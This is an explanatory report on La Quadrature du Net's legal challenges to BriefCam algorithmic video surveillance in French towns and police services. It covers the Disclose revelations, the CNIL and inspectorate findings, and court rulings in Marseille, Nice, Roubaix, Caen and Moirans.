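# La Quadrature du Net's legal actions against BriefCam and algorithmic video surveillance in French towns

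## BriefCam, the law on street cameras and the 2023 revelations

La Quadrature du Net is a French association that defends rights and freedoms on the internet. In 2019 it launched Technopolice, a campaign against police surveillance technology in public space, which local groups in Marseille, Lyon and elsewhere also carry on (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The association and these groups find out what towns have installed, publish their findings, and take some of them to court or to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. In one complaint to the CNIL, La Quadrature du Net acted for 15,248 people against the interior minister.

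Much of this work concerns algorithmic video surveillance (VSA in French), which uses software to automatically analyse camera footage and find, sort or follow people, vehicles or events. The association's main target has been BriefCam, a program made by an Israeli company of the same name, which Canon bought in 2018. The national police, the gendarmerie (the military force that polices much of rural and small-town France) and many municipal forces have used it. In the central lawsuit, the Grenoble administrative court ruled in January 2025 that the use of BriefCam by Moirans, a town in Isère in south-eastern France, was unlawful.

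### How BriefCam works

Street cameras record far more than anyone can watch. *Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), a report by three state inspectorates, cites the 2012 Mohamed Merah terrorism case, in which one investigator needed a year and a half to go through 10,000 hours of footage by eye. BriefCam condenses hours of video into minutes. It detects everything that moves in a recording, time-stamps it, and shows things that passed at different moments together on one screen.

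In its Moirans judgment, the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) relied on the user manual to describe the program's three modules. Review searches footage. Research turns what the software has detected into statistics and dashboards showing, for example, where people go in an area and how long they stay. Respond sends alerts when something matches a rule the user has set.

Suppose an officer is looking for a person in a red jacket who smashed a bus shelter. The officer loads the afternoon's recordings from several cameras into Review and filters for an adult-sized person in red. Other filters cover sex, type of clothing and direction of movement. The program returns small images, each with its time, and clicking one opens the original sequence. Once the officer has spotted the right person, a function called "appearance similarity" looks for similar figures on the other cameras, which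 helps trace the person's route through town. Neither the filters nor this function needs a face or a name. An adjustable threshold sets how close a match must be. Loosening it brings up more strangers in red coats, but tightening it may make the software miss the same person under a street lamp that makes the jacket look brown.

Officers can search for a vehicle by typing in its number plate, which the program looks for in the images as a string of letters and digits. According to Duthe and colleagues, the program would pick out lettering on the back of a van just as easily, and it has no link to the vehicle registers.

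Facial recognition instead compares faces in the video with photographs from outside the footage, of which the user can load up to 500. The software converts each face into a set of measurements, such as the distance between the eyes and the width of the nose, and looks for similar measurements in the video. These measurements are biometric data, which means data obtained by specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural features that allows the person to be uniquely identified. BriefCam added the function in November 2018. Moirans's lawyers argued in court that it was no cause for concern because it worked only with a licence. The inspectors found that, in the versions police services held from that date, the function was present by default and only an administrator could switch it off, although it also needed a particular graphics card. Whether a town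 could use facial recognition therefore depends on its software version, its contract and its computer hardware.

The red-jacket search is after-the-fact analysis, because it runs on recorded footage. Live analysis runs on images as the cameras film them, usually to send an alert to the control room. With Respond, an operator could set a rule in advance and wait for a matching figure to walk past. La Quadrature du Net argued in Technopolice's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), a briefing for members of parliament, that the distinction makes no technical sense, since the same settings pick out a "suspect" in an archive and a "suspicious event" on a live feed. This looks technically correct, since Respond includes everything that Review can do. French law still separates the two, because its rules depend on who uses the result and for what purpose.

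### The law on cameras and on their footage

Under the internal security code, a town that wants to film its streets needs a permit from the prefect, the state's representative in the département. According to *Mettre en place des dispositifs vidéo conformes* (2024), a guide for local authorities by the regulator, the CNIL, the permit lasts five years and can be renewed. It specifies who may view the recordings and how long the town may keep them, normally a month at most. The permitted purposes include preventing terrorism, protecting people and property in places exposed to assault, theft or drug dealing, and recording traffic offences and fly-tipping. The CNIL considers that the code alone does not allow a town to run analysis software on these cameras. A town will usually need a specific law or decree to do so, though it may count bicycles to plan a cycle lane without one.

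Besides the permit requirement, street cameras are subject to data protection rules under two European texts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most uses of personal data. The Police-Justice Directive, EU Directive 2016/680, covers data that authorities process to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. France's data protection act of 1978 contains the national rules for both. The purpose of the processing decides which text applies, so the same camera can fall under the GDPR when it checks paid parking and under the directive when an officer uses its footage to trace a vandal. For biometric data that identify a person, the French rules implementing the directive require the police to show absolute necessity and provide safeguards. In nearly all cases, the police also need a law or regulation that authorises the processing.

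French law also separates preventing disorder from investigating crime. Mayors prevent disorder through the municipal police, while a prosecutor or an investigating judge directs criminal investigations. In *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024), a statement on its inspections, CNIL concluded that municipal officers may not search footage for a suspect on their own initiative, because they cannot run their own criminal investigations. They may search it to answer a judicial request, meaning a prosecutor's or investigating officer's demand for the footage, if the search is necessary and the system is secure enough.

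Practice is looser than that. Duthe and colleagues heard that investigators sometimes ask a town's control room to check whether footage is worth seizing before they make a formal request, and that the operators may use the town's software to do so. The inspectors conceded that this "could raise certain legal questions" but did not pursue the point.

State investigators have a firmer legal basis for after-the-fact analysis. The code of criminal procedure lets them use software that helps compare information gathered in an investigation. A 2012 decree requires the force concerned to send the CNIL a commitment of compliance first, and a magistrate must authorise the software's use in each case.

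Live analysis had no comparable legal basis until the Olympics law of 19 May 2023. That law allowed it as an experiment, due to end on 31 March 2025, at sporting, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to safety. The software could flag a short list of predetermined incidents, such as a fire starting or a person lying on the ground after a fall. It could not use biometric data or facial recognition.

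In a written question to the interior minister, *Utilisation par l'État et les collectivités de logiciels de surveillance*, the opposition MP Bernalicis maintained that data protection law forbids VSA. The minister replied in June 2025 that the CNIL had never called the technology unlawful in principle, and had said only that live analysis for police intervention seemed to need its own legislation. The minister is right about the CNIL's wording, but no such legislation covers towns that use live alerts outside the Olympics experiment, so for them the result is much the same as a ban.

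Towns had some excuse for being confused about the law. More than 6,000 communes have cameras in public space, many with state subsidies, and a ministerial instruction of April 2021 on those subsidies encouraged experiments with automated image analysis. The state's central purchasing body listed analysis software in its catalogue and left buyers to check whether it was legal. The ministry did not remove such software from the list of what it would subsidise until February 2023, after the CNIL had set out its position. The committee that runs the subsidy fund then began asking applicants to certify that they did not use the software.

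### What Disclose published

The dispute reached the interior ministry on 14 November 2023, when Disclose, citing internal ministry documents, reported in *The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software* that the police had used BriefCam since 2015. The public security directorate of Seine-et-Marne, east of Paris, tried it first. In 2017 services in Rhône, Nord, Alpes-Maritimes and Haute-Garonne received it, as did a national unit that handles wiretaps and infiltration. The judicial police, the police prefectures of Paris and Marseille and the gendarmerie followed.

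The documents also showed that officials knew the police directorate had not declared the software to the CNIL. By May 2023 the directorate had still not carried out a data protection impact assessment, the written study of risks that the law requires before high-risk processing. At the end of 2020 one police official observed that, as some services had an undeclared tool, "it seems preferable not to talk about it". A senior officer repeated a few months later that the directorate had never declared it. Even so, in 2023 their superiors renewed the licences of three departmental services, using money from a fund financed by drug seizures.

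The CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), which closed its inspection of the ministry, confirmed this part of the story. It found that the ministry had used the software since 2015 and declared it eight years late. The breach of the duty to carry out an impact assessment was shorter than the article implies, because that duty dates only from June 2019 and the CNIL had generally allowed two years to comply.

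The evidence on facial recognition was weaker. The documents showed that the function existed and that the police knew about it. The user manual, which La Quadrature du Net had passed to the journalists, showed that it took only a few clicks, and an internal email of November 2022 listed faces among the software's features. In a legal note of May 2023, an official of the national public security directorate warned superiors that face matching was forbidden outside strict limits. The note suggests concern but does not prove that anyone had used the function. For the claim that officers "actively" used facial recognition, without supervision or judicial request, Disclose relied on one unnamed source inside the national police. It quoted the source as saying that any officer in an equipped service could ask to use BriefCam by sending in a video or photo. That statement describes easy access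 to the program but does not describe a specific face search. The police directorate did not answer the journalists' questions.

The article gave two figures for the number of towns with BriefCam. Florian Leibovici, the company's European sales director, said municipal police had the software in "more than a hundred cities", and the article named Nice, Roanne, Aulnay-sous-Bois, Perpignan and Roubaix. A subheading put the number at nearly 200 without giving a source. The lower figure is safer, though Leibovici had a reason to make the product sound popular. Neither figure shows which modules the towns had bought or how often anyone used them.

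La Quadrature du Net responded the same day in *French National Police Use of AI-Powered Video-Surveillance Subject to Criminal Law* (2023) that it had long suspected national police use.

### The state's answer

The next day, the CNIL decided to carry out an inspection. On 17 November the gendarmerie ordered its units to stop using BriefCam, citing legal uncertainty. The national police regularised the software by sending the CNIL the missing commitment of compliance on 14 December and an impact assessment on 3 January 2024. They also told investigators to stop using it pending the results of an inquiry, which the minister had ordered from the inspectorates of the police, the gendarmerie and the ministry's administration. The inspectors submitted their report on 15 February 2024, and the ministry published it on 28 October.

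Duthe and colleagues had few records to work from, because BriefCam's logs are deleted after 365 days by default and never recorded which functions an officer had switched on. The inspectors therefore asked the services to declare their licences and uses, held about thirty interviews, and relied on the memory of staff who still worked there. They counted 57 working licences and 563 uses, 177 by the police between 2015 and 2023 and 386 by the gendarmerie in 2022 and 2023 alone. They called the total a minimum. Seven of the 18 police services with the software reported using it once or never, while one, in Toulouse, accounted for almost a third of all police uses.

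The inspectors found one use of facial recognition among the 563 cases, during the investigation of the summer 2023 riots. Investigators loaded photographs of suspected rioters, some from the national criminal records file, and the software found some of those people in street footage. Further inquiries cleared them, and the police arrested none of them. The inspectors said plainly that the search was illegal, and contrasted this single case with the phrase "actively used".

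That is a weak rebuttal, because the count depends on services reporting their own unlawful acts, and the inspectors' certainty about the services' good faith is no substitute for a log. The CNIL could not settle the question either when it visited the gendarmerie's criminal intelligence service in May 2024. Staff said the function was closer to an appearance search and would accept even a photograph of someone's back. The CNIL noted that a document in the file appeared to contradict this, but it could test nothing because the service had removed the equipment two months earlier. The record therefore establishes one illegal search but neither confirms nor refutes the unnamed source's account. The evidence on live analysis is better. The inspectors found that the police and gendarmerie had only ever bought Review, and the CNIL found no live use in the ministry services it checked.

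The report explains how the software went eight years without a legal status. Officers thought of it as a "super video recorder" or a big magnifying glass, and nobody carried out a legal assessment before buying it. In 2017 the police directorate asked the ministry's lawyers for a decree on video analysis, without naming BriefCam, but received no reply. Investigators put the original images in the case file and never mentioned the software that had found them, so defendants had no way of knowing there was something to contest. The inspectors remarked in a footnote that this omission made a challenge unlikely.

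The inspectors had no doubt that BriefCam was useful. They blamed the low figures on a lack of training and on investigators who had never heard of the program. Their best example was an assault by a man on a scooter, filmed from too far away to show his face but clearly enough to show an unusual two-tone T-shirt. Investigators seized the town's footage day after day and ran the appearance search on hundreds of hours of it, which meant sifting through large numbers of passers-by. Nearly ten days after the attack, the search picked out a man in the same shirt, and they arrested the attacker. The inspectors gave no count of cases solved and no comparison with cases in which officers had watched the footage themselves. They recommended that the police lift their suspension at once and that both forces use BriefCam until a state-built replacement, Système V, was ready.

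The ministry broadly accepted this. In a June 2025 reply to another opposition MP, Saintoul (*Utilisation illégale du logiciel Briefcam par la police nationale*), the minister said that a small number of police investigation services were using BriefCam again. The gendarmerie had sent its own declaration in October 2024 but had not reinstalled the program. By then, Canon had withdrawn facial recognition from the version it sells in France, and the CNIL, in its November 2024 decision, had given the ministry formal notice to remove or disable it.

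The inquiry did not cover municipal police. Duthe and colleagues nevertheless wrote, without giving reasons, that local authorities' use of such software raised no legal objection in itself, provided the authorities kept within their powers. La Quadrature du Net had been arguing the opposite before the Grenoble court since August 2021.

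## Finding out what a town uses and getting a judge to hear the case

The Grenoble case began with Bastien Le Querrec, a resident of Moirans who wanted to know what software his town had bought. He was also a member of La Quadrature du Net, which named him as its representative in *Requête introductive d'instance* (2023), a court filing against Marseille.

### The Moirans documents

Le Querrec described his search in *Briefcam à Moirans (38)*, a thread on Technopolice's forum. He was astonished to find the town listed as equipped with BriefCam in a report by AN2V, a video surveillance trade association. Moirans had decided to install some sixty cameras after tensions over a Travellers' camp in 2015, but no council meeting had mentioned automated analysis. On 25 July 2020 he asked the town hall for every document on the cameras, BriefCam and the reseller, Nomadys.

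The town sent a partial reply. It blacked out 52 pages of the technical specifications, the locations of the cameras and even the locations of the signs that tell people about them. It released only the cover page of the maintenance contract. The parts left readable showed that a network contractor, SPIE CityNetworks, had won an ordinary contract for street cameras. The specifications called for software to control the cameras and to store and view the images. The closest thing to analysis in them was an ambiguous mention of functions built into the cameras, such as detecting when something crosses a line.

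BriefCam's name appeared only in the minutes of meetings held after SPIE had won the contract. In August 2018 SPIE was due to provide a cost update that included "the Briefcam video analysis software", and according to the September minutes, a demonstration was planned for 17 October. The last minutes he received dated from November, so he could show that the town had looked at the program but not that the town used it.

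He took the matter to the commission on access to administrative documents, which reviews refusals, and made a second request on 25 February 2021. The town eventually released three more sets of minutes, according to which the program had been in service since January or February 2019. The mayor wrote to the commission on 1 December 2020 and 9 May 2021. The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble later relied on both letters as evidence that the town had chosen to use BriefCam.

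It is less clear how the French user manual became public. When Le Querrec wrote on the forum, he still had no document about BriefCam itself. In court, he and the association cited the town's possession of the manual as a sign that the town used the program, and the town then filed the manual in its defence. The court did not identify it as the copy that La Quadrature du Net gave Disclose. It may well be the same one, since the association was a party to the case and the town filed its first defence five months before the article, but this is a guess.

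Le Querrec reasoned that other towns might also have acquired BriefCam through a routine camera contract, without anyone announcing it. He suggested searching public procurement notices for SPIE's other contracts and sending document requests to the towns involved.

### Choosing an action

Someone with documents like these can go to an administrative court in several ways. In an annulment action, the claimant asks the court to strike down a public body's decision. The claimant does not have to show urgency and gets a full ruling on legality, but there has to be a decision to challenge, and the wait is long. Moirans filed its first defence almost two years after the claimants sued.

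An urgent application is much faster. A judge can suspend a decision already being challenged in an annulment action if the matter is urgent and the decision's legality is in serious doubt. Under a separate procedure, the *référé-liberté*, a judge is supposed to rule within 48 hours on a serious and manifestly unlawful breach of a fundamental freedom. Orders under both procedures are provisional, and the claimants have little time to test what the town tells the judge.

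If a town bought the software under a contract, someone who is not a party to that contract can also ask the court to end it. The claimant then has a specific document to challenge, but the court will consider only a few kinds of argument.

In Marseille, La Quadrature du Net tried most of these and lost each time. The city had advertised for an "intelligent" video surveillance system in 2015 and awarded the contract to the company SNEF in November 2018. On 11 December 2019 the magazine Télérama reported that software would soon analyse footage from about fifty cameras. In January 2020 the association and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, brought an annulment action and asked a judge to suspend the project in the meantime.

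The judge refused on 7 February. The Tribunal administratif de Marseille's digest of rulings, the *Lettre de jurisprudence*, explains that a press article, however well documented it seemed, could not by itself establish that the city had taken a decision. The contract notices of 2015 and 2018 did not corroborate the article.

Three days later the associations applied again, with contract papers that the city had released in response to a document request. The Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2020) rejected this application on 11 March and ordered them to pay the city 1,500 euros. The judge found no decision in the papers separate from the one to sign the contract. She also set aside the Télérama article on the grounds that it was about facial recognition in high schools. That description seems incomplete, because the passage the association later quoted in its appeal brief, *Requête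 d'appel*, is about the city's control room and its ability to spot brawls or follow a demonstration. The court dismissed the annulment action in May.

La Quadrature du Net then asked the city to cancel the contract, received no answer, and sued on 3 December 2020. The city replied that the association did not have a sufficiently direct interest in the matter. La Quadrature du Net (2022) answered that shutting out associations would let a town escape review simply by using a contract.

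The Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2023) dismissed the suit on 2 June 2023 without settling that point. It held that an outsider to the contract can rely on only three grounds: a law that obliges the public body to end the contract, an irregularity so serious that the judge would have to raise it unprompted, or a manifest conflict between continuing the contract and the general interest. The association therefore could not rely on its complaint that the city had signed without an impact assessment.

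The court found that the city had not handed police work to a private company, because the software would only alert municipal operators, who would still watch the images and judge what they saw. It also accepted that the city had suspended the project at the design stage in September 2020. About fifty test cameras remained, but they were cut off from the main network, their footage was erased within ten days, and access was limited to the project team. The court reasoned that continuing the contract in this state was not manifestly against the general interest, even if the planned data processing was excessive.

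This part of the judgment is weak. In its appeal, the association pointed out that having fifty cameras filming the street under the contract is hard to reconcile with the contract's suspension. The local outlet Marsactu had also reported, in *La Ville de Marseille développe la vidéosurveillance intelligente malgré son moratoire*, that the city's own lawyer had admitted preparations never stopped. The appeal was still pending in July 2024, and its outcome is unclear.

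A challenge to a contract succeeded in Orléans on 12 July 2024. The city had contracted with the company Sensivic for microphones, linked to its cameras, that listened for unusual sounds in the street. According to La Quadrature du Net's *First victory in court against AI-powered audio surveillance*, the city defended them as a mere "air vibration detector". The court held that the system processed personal data, because an operator could use the linked cameras to identify people. It ruled the system unlawful because no law had authorised it. The court also accepted that an association could challenge such a contract.

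The court in the Orléans case ruled on the contract, which provided for linking microphones to the cameras, even though the city had disconnected them before the ruling and the CNIL had considered the problem solved. In Marseille, the judges asked how far the city had actually got with its project. A contract challenge therefore looks most promising when the contract itself describes the unlawful function, though another court could still follow the Marseille approach. Such a challenge offered little in Moirans because the contract did not mention video analysis.

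### How the Moirans case passed the admissibility tests

Le Querrec and La Quadrature du Net brought an annulment action on 5 August 2021. The town gave several reasons why the court should not hear the case, the first being that there was no decision for it to annul.

The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble answered this by finding a revealed decision, meaning one that nobody formally wrote or published but that a court infers from other documents. From the mayor's letters, the meeting minutes and the record of a CNIL inspection, it inferred that the town had decided at the end of 2018 to install and use BriefCam. The inspection took place on 7 November 2023, so some of the proof came more than two years after the claimants had sued. The town could not dismiss the choice as a preparatory step, since no formal decision had followed. The court added that the decision affected residents enough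 to be open to challenge even if facial recognition was switched off.

The town next argued that the claimants were too late, because BriefCam was part of the SPIE contract, which outsiders could contest only within two months of the award notice of 12 April 2018. The court found that the contract's specifications covered only the software needed to control the cameras and the masking devices. BriefCam did far more than that, so the decision to use it was separate from the contract and the two-month limit did not apply. The vague wording that had frustrated Le Querrec therefore helped to save his case. The town had also weakened its own argument by telling the court, when it denied that any decision existed, that the contract did not cover analysis software.

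This is the main difference from Marseille, where the contract was for "intelligent" video surveillance and every document related to that contract. A town that openly buys analysis software may therefore be harder to sue through an annulment action than one that quietly adds it later. This odd result is why the Orléans ruling on contracts matters to the association.

The claimants also had to show a sufficient interest in the case. Le Querrec, a Moirans resident, stated that two cameras at the gendarmerie filmed the cul-de-sac where he lived. The town did not dispute this, and the court accepted it.

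La Quadrature du Net had more difficulty getting its case heard, because a national association normally cannot challenge a decision that applies only in one place. The court recognised an exception where the decision raises questions that go beyond local circumstances, particularly about civil liberties. It found that BriefCam's use in Moirans raised such questions, and that they matched the association's stated purpose of defending privacy and personal data. Much the same reasoning could apply to almost any town that uses the program. If other courts agree, the association could sue where no resident is willing to, though it would still be safer to sue alongside a resident who has a camera outside their door.

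### The urgent applications of November 2023

While the Moirans case was awaiting judgment, other organisations tried the 48-hour procedure. On 20 November 2023, six days after the Disclose article, they filed applications against Nice, Roubaix and Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of communes on the Normandy coast. La Quadrature du Net was not a party to these cases. The claimants, in varying combinations, were the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the union federation Solidaires, the Syndicat de la magistrature (a magistrates' union), the Syndicat des avocats de France (a lawyers' union) and the Association de défense des libertés constitutionnelles. One individual joined them in the Nice case.

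Cœur Côte Fleurie filed no defence and sent nobody to the hearing. The Tribunal administratif de Caen (2023) therefore based its 22 November ruling on an uncontested account of what BriefCam could do and on a press release in which Cœur Côte Fleurie said it relied on the program daily to advance investigations. The judge found a serious and manifestly unlawful breach of privacy. No law or regulation covered the system, and nobody had argued that less intrusive means would not work. He gave Cœur Côte Fleurie five days to erase the personal data, except for one copy that it had to deposit with the CNIL. The claimants had also asked him to order an immediate end to the use of the software, but his order dealt only with the data.

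Nice did defend itself, telling the judge that it had tried BriefCam at the 2016 European football championship and the 2019 carnival, no longer used it, and had never activated its facial recognition licence. Its main evidence was an email that a deputy head of its IT department wrote on the day of the hearing. The claimants relied on the Disclose findings, but the Tribunal administratif de Nice (2023) held that these findings, which concerned the national police and many municipal forces, did not prove that Nice was currently using facial recognition. The judge rejected the applications on 23 November and ordered the claimants to pay the city 3,000 euros. Much like the associations in Marseille, the claimants had press reports but no documents from the town showing current use.

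Roubaix admitted using BriefCam but said it did so only to search recorded footage for number plates in response to judicial requests. It counted 23 such uses in the past year. It produced a letter in which the reseller, Lumatech, stated that face detection was off and that the town lacked the administrator account needed to turn it on. The claimants replied that the judge should assess what the software allowed the town to do, regardless of how the town used it.

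The Tribunal administratif de Lille (2023) sided with Roubaix on 29 November, holding that such limited use did not process personal data. The reasoning is hard to follow. The judge described a function that picks people out by height, skin colour, clothing and way of moving, then treated it as unavailable because of a letter about faces. BriefCam's clothing and size filters do not need a face, so the letter did not show that Roubaix could not use them.

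Only Cœur Côte Fleurie appears to have appealed. On 21 December 2023 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the Caen order. Conerardy and Estanol (2024), in the law firm article *Intelligence artificielle et vidéosurveillance*, explain that Cœur Côte Fleurie used the program for after-the-fact number plate searches and for mobility statistics. Carrying out the order had also damaged the software and left it unusable for several weeks. The Conseil d'État took into account that the CNIL had announced inspections, and found no urgency that called for an immediate order.

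Conerardy and Estanol conclude that the applications failed for lack of proof that the towns used biometric functions. This explains the outcomes in Nice and Roubaix well but the appeal less well, because a finding that a matter is not urgent does not decide whether the use was lawful.

The Caen order prompted Cœur Côte Fleurie to hire a security consultancy to show that it had not used facial recognition. The consultancy examined the servers on 6 and 7 December. CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique* found that facial recognition was off at the time of the audit, but that the logs showed one use in the previous year. On 28 February 2023, someone using the IT department's account had added an image to a face watchlist and deleted it eight seconds later.

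CNPP concluded that the group had not actively used the function. Eight seconds looks more like a test than a search for a suspect. But the logs covered only that year, while the group had owned BriefCam since 2016, and the consultancy was working for the party under suspicion. The audit is still better evidence than the email from Nice or the reseller's letter from Roubaix, because it is based on the system's own records. It took more than two weeks to arrive, which is too long for a judge who is meant to rule within 48 hours.

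### Criminal law and complaints to the CNIL

In its statement on the Disclose article, La Quadrature du Net said that the national police's use of the software fell under criminal law. It is unclear whether the group later filed a criminal complaint.

La Quadrature du Net had already prepared its collective complaint to the CNIL for 15,248 people. French data protection law lets people give an association a mandate to act for them. La Quadrature collected these mandates through a website between 24 May and 24 September 2022, from people whom street cameras had filmed. In *Plainte au titre de l'article 38 de la loi no 78-17*, it asked the CNIL to sanction the interior minister and to check whether the prefects' camera permits were legal.

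The complaint depends on treating the minister as jointly responsible for the towns' cameras. Prefects, who answer to the minister, issue the camera permits and set their terms, and the ministry subsidises the cameras. The association argued that the minister therefore decides, together with the towns, why and how cameras film people. Besides VSA, it attacked ordinary cameras, which it called disproportionate. It cited the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, which in 2020 found no overall correlation between cameras and levels of street crime or clear-up rates.

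A complaint like this covers the whole country, so no one has to find a hidden decision in a particular town. Its breadth is also a weakness, because it challenges ordinary cameras, which the law expressly permits, along with software that the law does not expressly permit. The argument based on permits is stronger against the cameras than against VSA, because if a permit does not cover analysis software, as the CNIL believes, a prefect who signs one has not chosen the software. The ministry's past encouragement of experiments with automated analysis is a stronger argument against VSA.

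The CNIL can also enter a control room and examine the system, which neither an association nor a resident can do. In Moirans, an inspection gave the claimants evidence they could not have obtained through document requests. In Roubaix, one helped the town, which told the judge that the CNIL had inspected its cameras in April 2023 and found no breach.

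## Proving the use unlawful: the Moirans case

Le Querrec's documents showed that Moirans had installed BriefCam but contained little about how its officers used it. The best evidence of their use came from the CNIL's inspection on 7 November 2023.

### What the town did and how it defended itself

The inspectors found that the program analysed recordings from 38 cameras. According to the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble, the municipal police used it mainly when someone had dumped waste or damaged street furniture, and to recognise number plates. The town also used it for the gendarmerie, under an agreement with the state. The court did not give the terms of that agreement or the number of searches, so it is unclear how many answered a judicial request.

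The town argued that, given how it used BriefCam, having the program did not amount to processing personal data. It filed statements from the head of its municipal police and camera service. The town said that facial recognition needed a separate licence and that it had never activated two of the program's three modules, Research (statistics) and Respond (alerts). It admitted using the third, Review, which searches footage.

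Le Querrec and the association challenged the decision, arguing that the town had carried out no impact assessment and had not consulted the CNIL. They said that no law allowed a municipal force to run such software, least of all to investigate crime. They also argued that the processing was excessive and had no defined purpose, that residents had no information about it and no way to object, and that BriefCam processed biometric data without the absolute necessity the law requires. In February 2024 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the Syndicat de la magistrature and the Syndicat des avocats de France joined the case on their side.

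The CNIL then sent the court its observations on 2 December 2024, four days before the planned hearing, and the court postponed the hearing to 20 December. The claimants' lawyer, FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh, replied on 16 December in *Observations à la suite du mémoire de la CNIL*. He had reason to make the CNIL's arguments look weak, but the regulator's public statement of 5 December confirms the most important one, that a town may run searches to answer a judicial request. The two sides also disagreed about biometric data.

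### The dispute over biometric data

The legal definition of biometric data has three parts: specific technical processing, a link to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and unique identification. Everyone agreed that facial recognition involves biometric data, but the CNIL told the court that searching recorded footage by a person's appearance does not.

If a Moirans officer wants to find a woman in a green coat who left a mattress beside the recycling bins, BriefCam analyses the images so that the officer can filter the people in them. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh described this as specific technical processing, and that description seems right.

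He then went through the filters in the user manual. Those for "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" concern the body, and those for direction, speed and loitering concern behaviour. He also counted clothing as a physical characteristic. This stretches the term, because the woman can take her coat off, but his argument still holds if the officer uses one of the other filters.

Unique identification is harder to establish, since a search for women in green coats returns all of them. The lawyer answered that distinguishing one person from a crowd is enough to identify them, even without a name. He pointed out that facial recognition is biometric even when no database connects the face to a name. He quoted Robin Médard Inghilterra, a law lecturer at Université Paris I, who thinks that applying several of BriefCam's filters singles a person out and therefore identifies them uniquely. The program can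 also show the person it has found separately from the rest of the scene.

He is right about names. But BriefCam would also cut out the image of every other woman in a green coat, so this display does not show that the data identify only one of them. The "appearance similarity" function is better evidence for his side, because the officer starts from one particular woman and looks for her on other cameras. Even then, the program offers a set of lookalikes and the officer has to choose. The lawyer was probably wrong to treat the filters and appearance similarity as a single function in the reply, because a court could reasonably find that appearance similarity is biometric and the filters are not.

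If the court had accepted the argument, Moirans would have had to show that the processing was absolutely necessary and authorised by a law or regulation. French courts have not always been strict about necessity. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec (2026), in *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report*, describe a 2022 ruling in which the Conseil d'État accepted facial recognition on the national criminal records file, partly because officers could not compare several million photographs by hand. They object that, on this reasoning, the state could justify more intrusive processing simply by collecting more data. They contrast the ruling with a January 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, under which necessity depends on whether less intrusive means would work just as well.

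Moirans would have struggled under either approach. An officer who knows where the mattress is can watch the footage from the nearest camera, and a town with 38 cameras doesn't have millions of faces to compare. Moirans would also have failed because no legal text authorised its use of the software.

The biometric argument therefore mattered less to the outcome in Moirans than to police use elsewhere. In its November 2024 decision on the interior ministry, the CNIL wrote that Parliament has not authorised systems that identify or characterise people in public space from their biometric data. It applied this rule to facial recognition and left investigators free to search by appearance. If a court held that appearance searches are also biometric, the CNIL would have to forbid them or change its rule.

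### The dispute over judicial requests

The CNIL's second argument starts from a category of software that state investigators may use to cross-check information in criminal cases. In January 2023 the interior ministry's lawyers concluded that BriefCam belonged in this category. The CNIL accepted this in its decision on the ministry, provided that the police follow the rules for such software.

It then went further for towns. According to the claimants' lawyer, it relied on the category of cross-checking software to tell the Grenoble court that the code of criminal procedure was an "acceptable" basis for a town's searches in response to judicial requests.

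FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh replied that a request obliges a town to hand over what it already holds but gives it no power to investigate. If a gendarme asks for Tuesday afternoon's footage from the station car park, the town copies the footage and the gendarme looks for the suspect. In his view, town staff who pick out the suspect are doing the gendarme's job, with or without software.

This goes rather far, since taken literally it would stop an operator from checking that a camera had caught an accident before copying the recording. The provisions on requests also expressly cover information from computer systems, and anyone who answers a request usually has to search for something. A bank that is asked for all payments to a certain person has to look through its accounts, and the CNIL can fairly say that a town that is asked for images of a particular van is in the same position.

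The lawyer's argument from the wording of the law on cross-checking software was stronger. The law lists the services that may use such software, and towns are not included: the list covers the national police, the gendarmerie and a service under the budget minister that conducts judicial inquiries. The CNIL said in its December 2024 statement that only judicial police officers and agents may use it. Running the search on an investigator's behalf does not seem to exempt a municipal control room from this restriction.

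The law also describes software that helps investigators use and compare information about "modes opératoires", the methods people use to commit offences. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh argued that a jacket's colour or a pedestrian's direction is not a criminal method, and that nothing in the manual suggests BriefCam can analyse one. If he is right, the police cannot rely on this law either. The CNIL disagreed, but in a November 2024 letter it also asked the ministry to finish amending the 2012 decree so that it explicitly mentions video analysis. That request helps the claimants, who maintained that a law permitting this kind of surveillance must be clear and foreseeable.

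The lawyer drew another argument from a transport security bill then before Parliament. One article, which a committee later removed, would have allowed the national railway and the Paris transport operator to run such searches in response to judicial requests. He took the article as proof that no legal basis existed. The article is some evidence of this, but legislators often spell out a power that may already exist so that nobody can challenge it.

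An older case is harder for the CNIL to explain. According to a text published by the Assemblée nationale, the CNIL objected to a system in Gujan-Mestras, a town in south-western France, that would have recorded number plates and photographs of vehicles in bulk. It considered that possibly giving the data to investigators on request was not a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose for collecting them. A town that keeps analysis software running in case a prosecutor asks for it to be used has much the same problem with its purpose, even if the CNIL could answer that Moirans already had a permit for its cameras and that searching existing footage collects nothing new.

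### The judgment

The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble ruled on 24 January 2025. It first addressed the town's claim that it was not processing personal data. The court held that images of a person are personal data if they make it possible to identify that person, regardless of how the town uses the software. The Lille judge had taken the opposite view in the Roubaix case.

Filming identifiable people would not have been enough to prove the use unlawful, since any street camera does that and the prefect had authorised the cameras. The court therefore examined Review, listing its search filters, appearance similarity function and adjustable match threshold. With these tools the town could organise, use and compare the information in the images. The court held that this was a separate act of processing from filming people and storing the footage. It made no difference that other modules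 were inactive or that the town had no facial recognition licence.

The processing came under the Police-Justice Directive and the part of the French data protection act that implements it, because of what the town and the gendarmerie used BriefCam for. The court read their basic rules together with the right to privacy in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and concluded that a public authority may process personal data only for legitimate purposes and in a way that is adequate and proportionate to them. It set a stricter requirement for software that systematically and automatically analyses street camera footage. An authority that uses such software must put particular safeguards in place to protect privacy, because the software can greatly increase the amount and precision of the information that the authority gets from the images.

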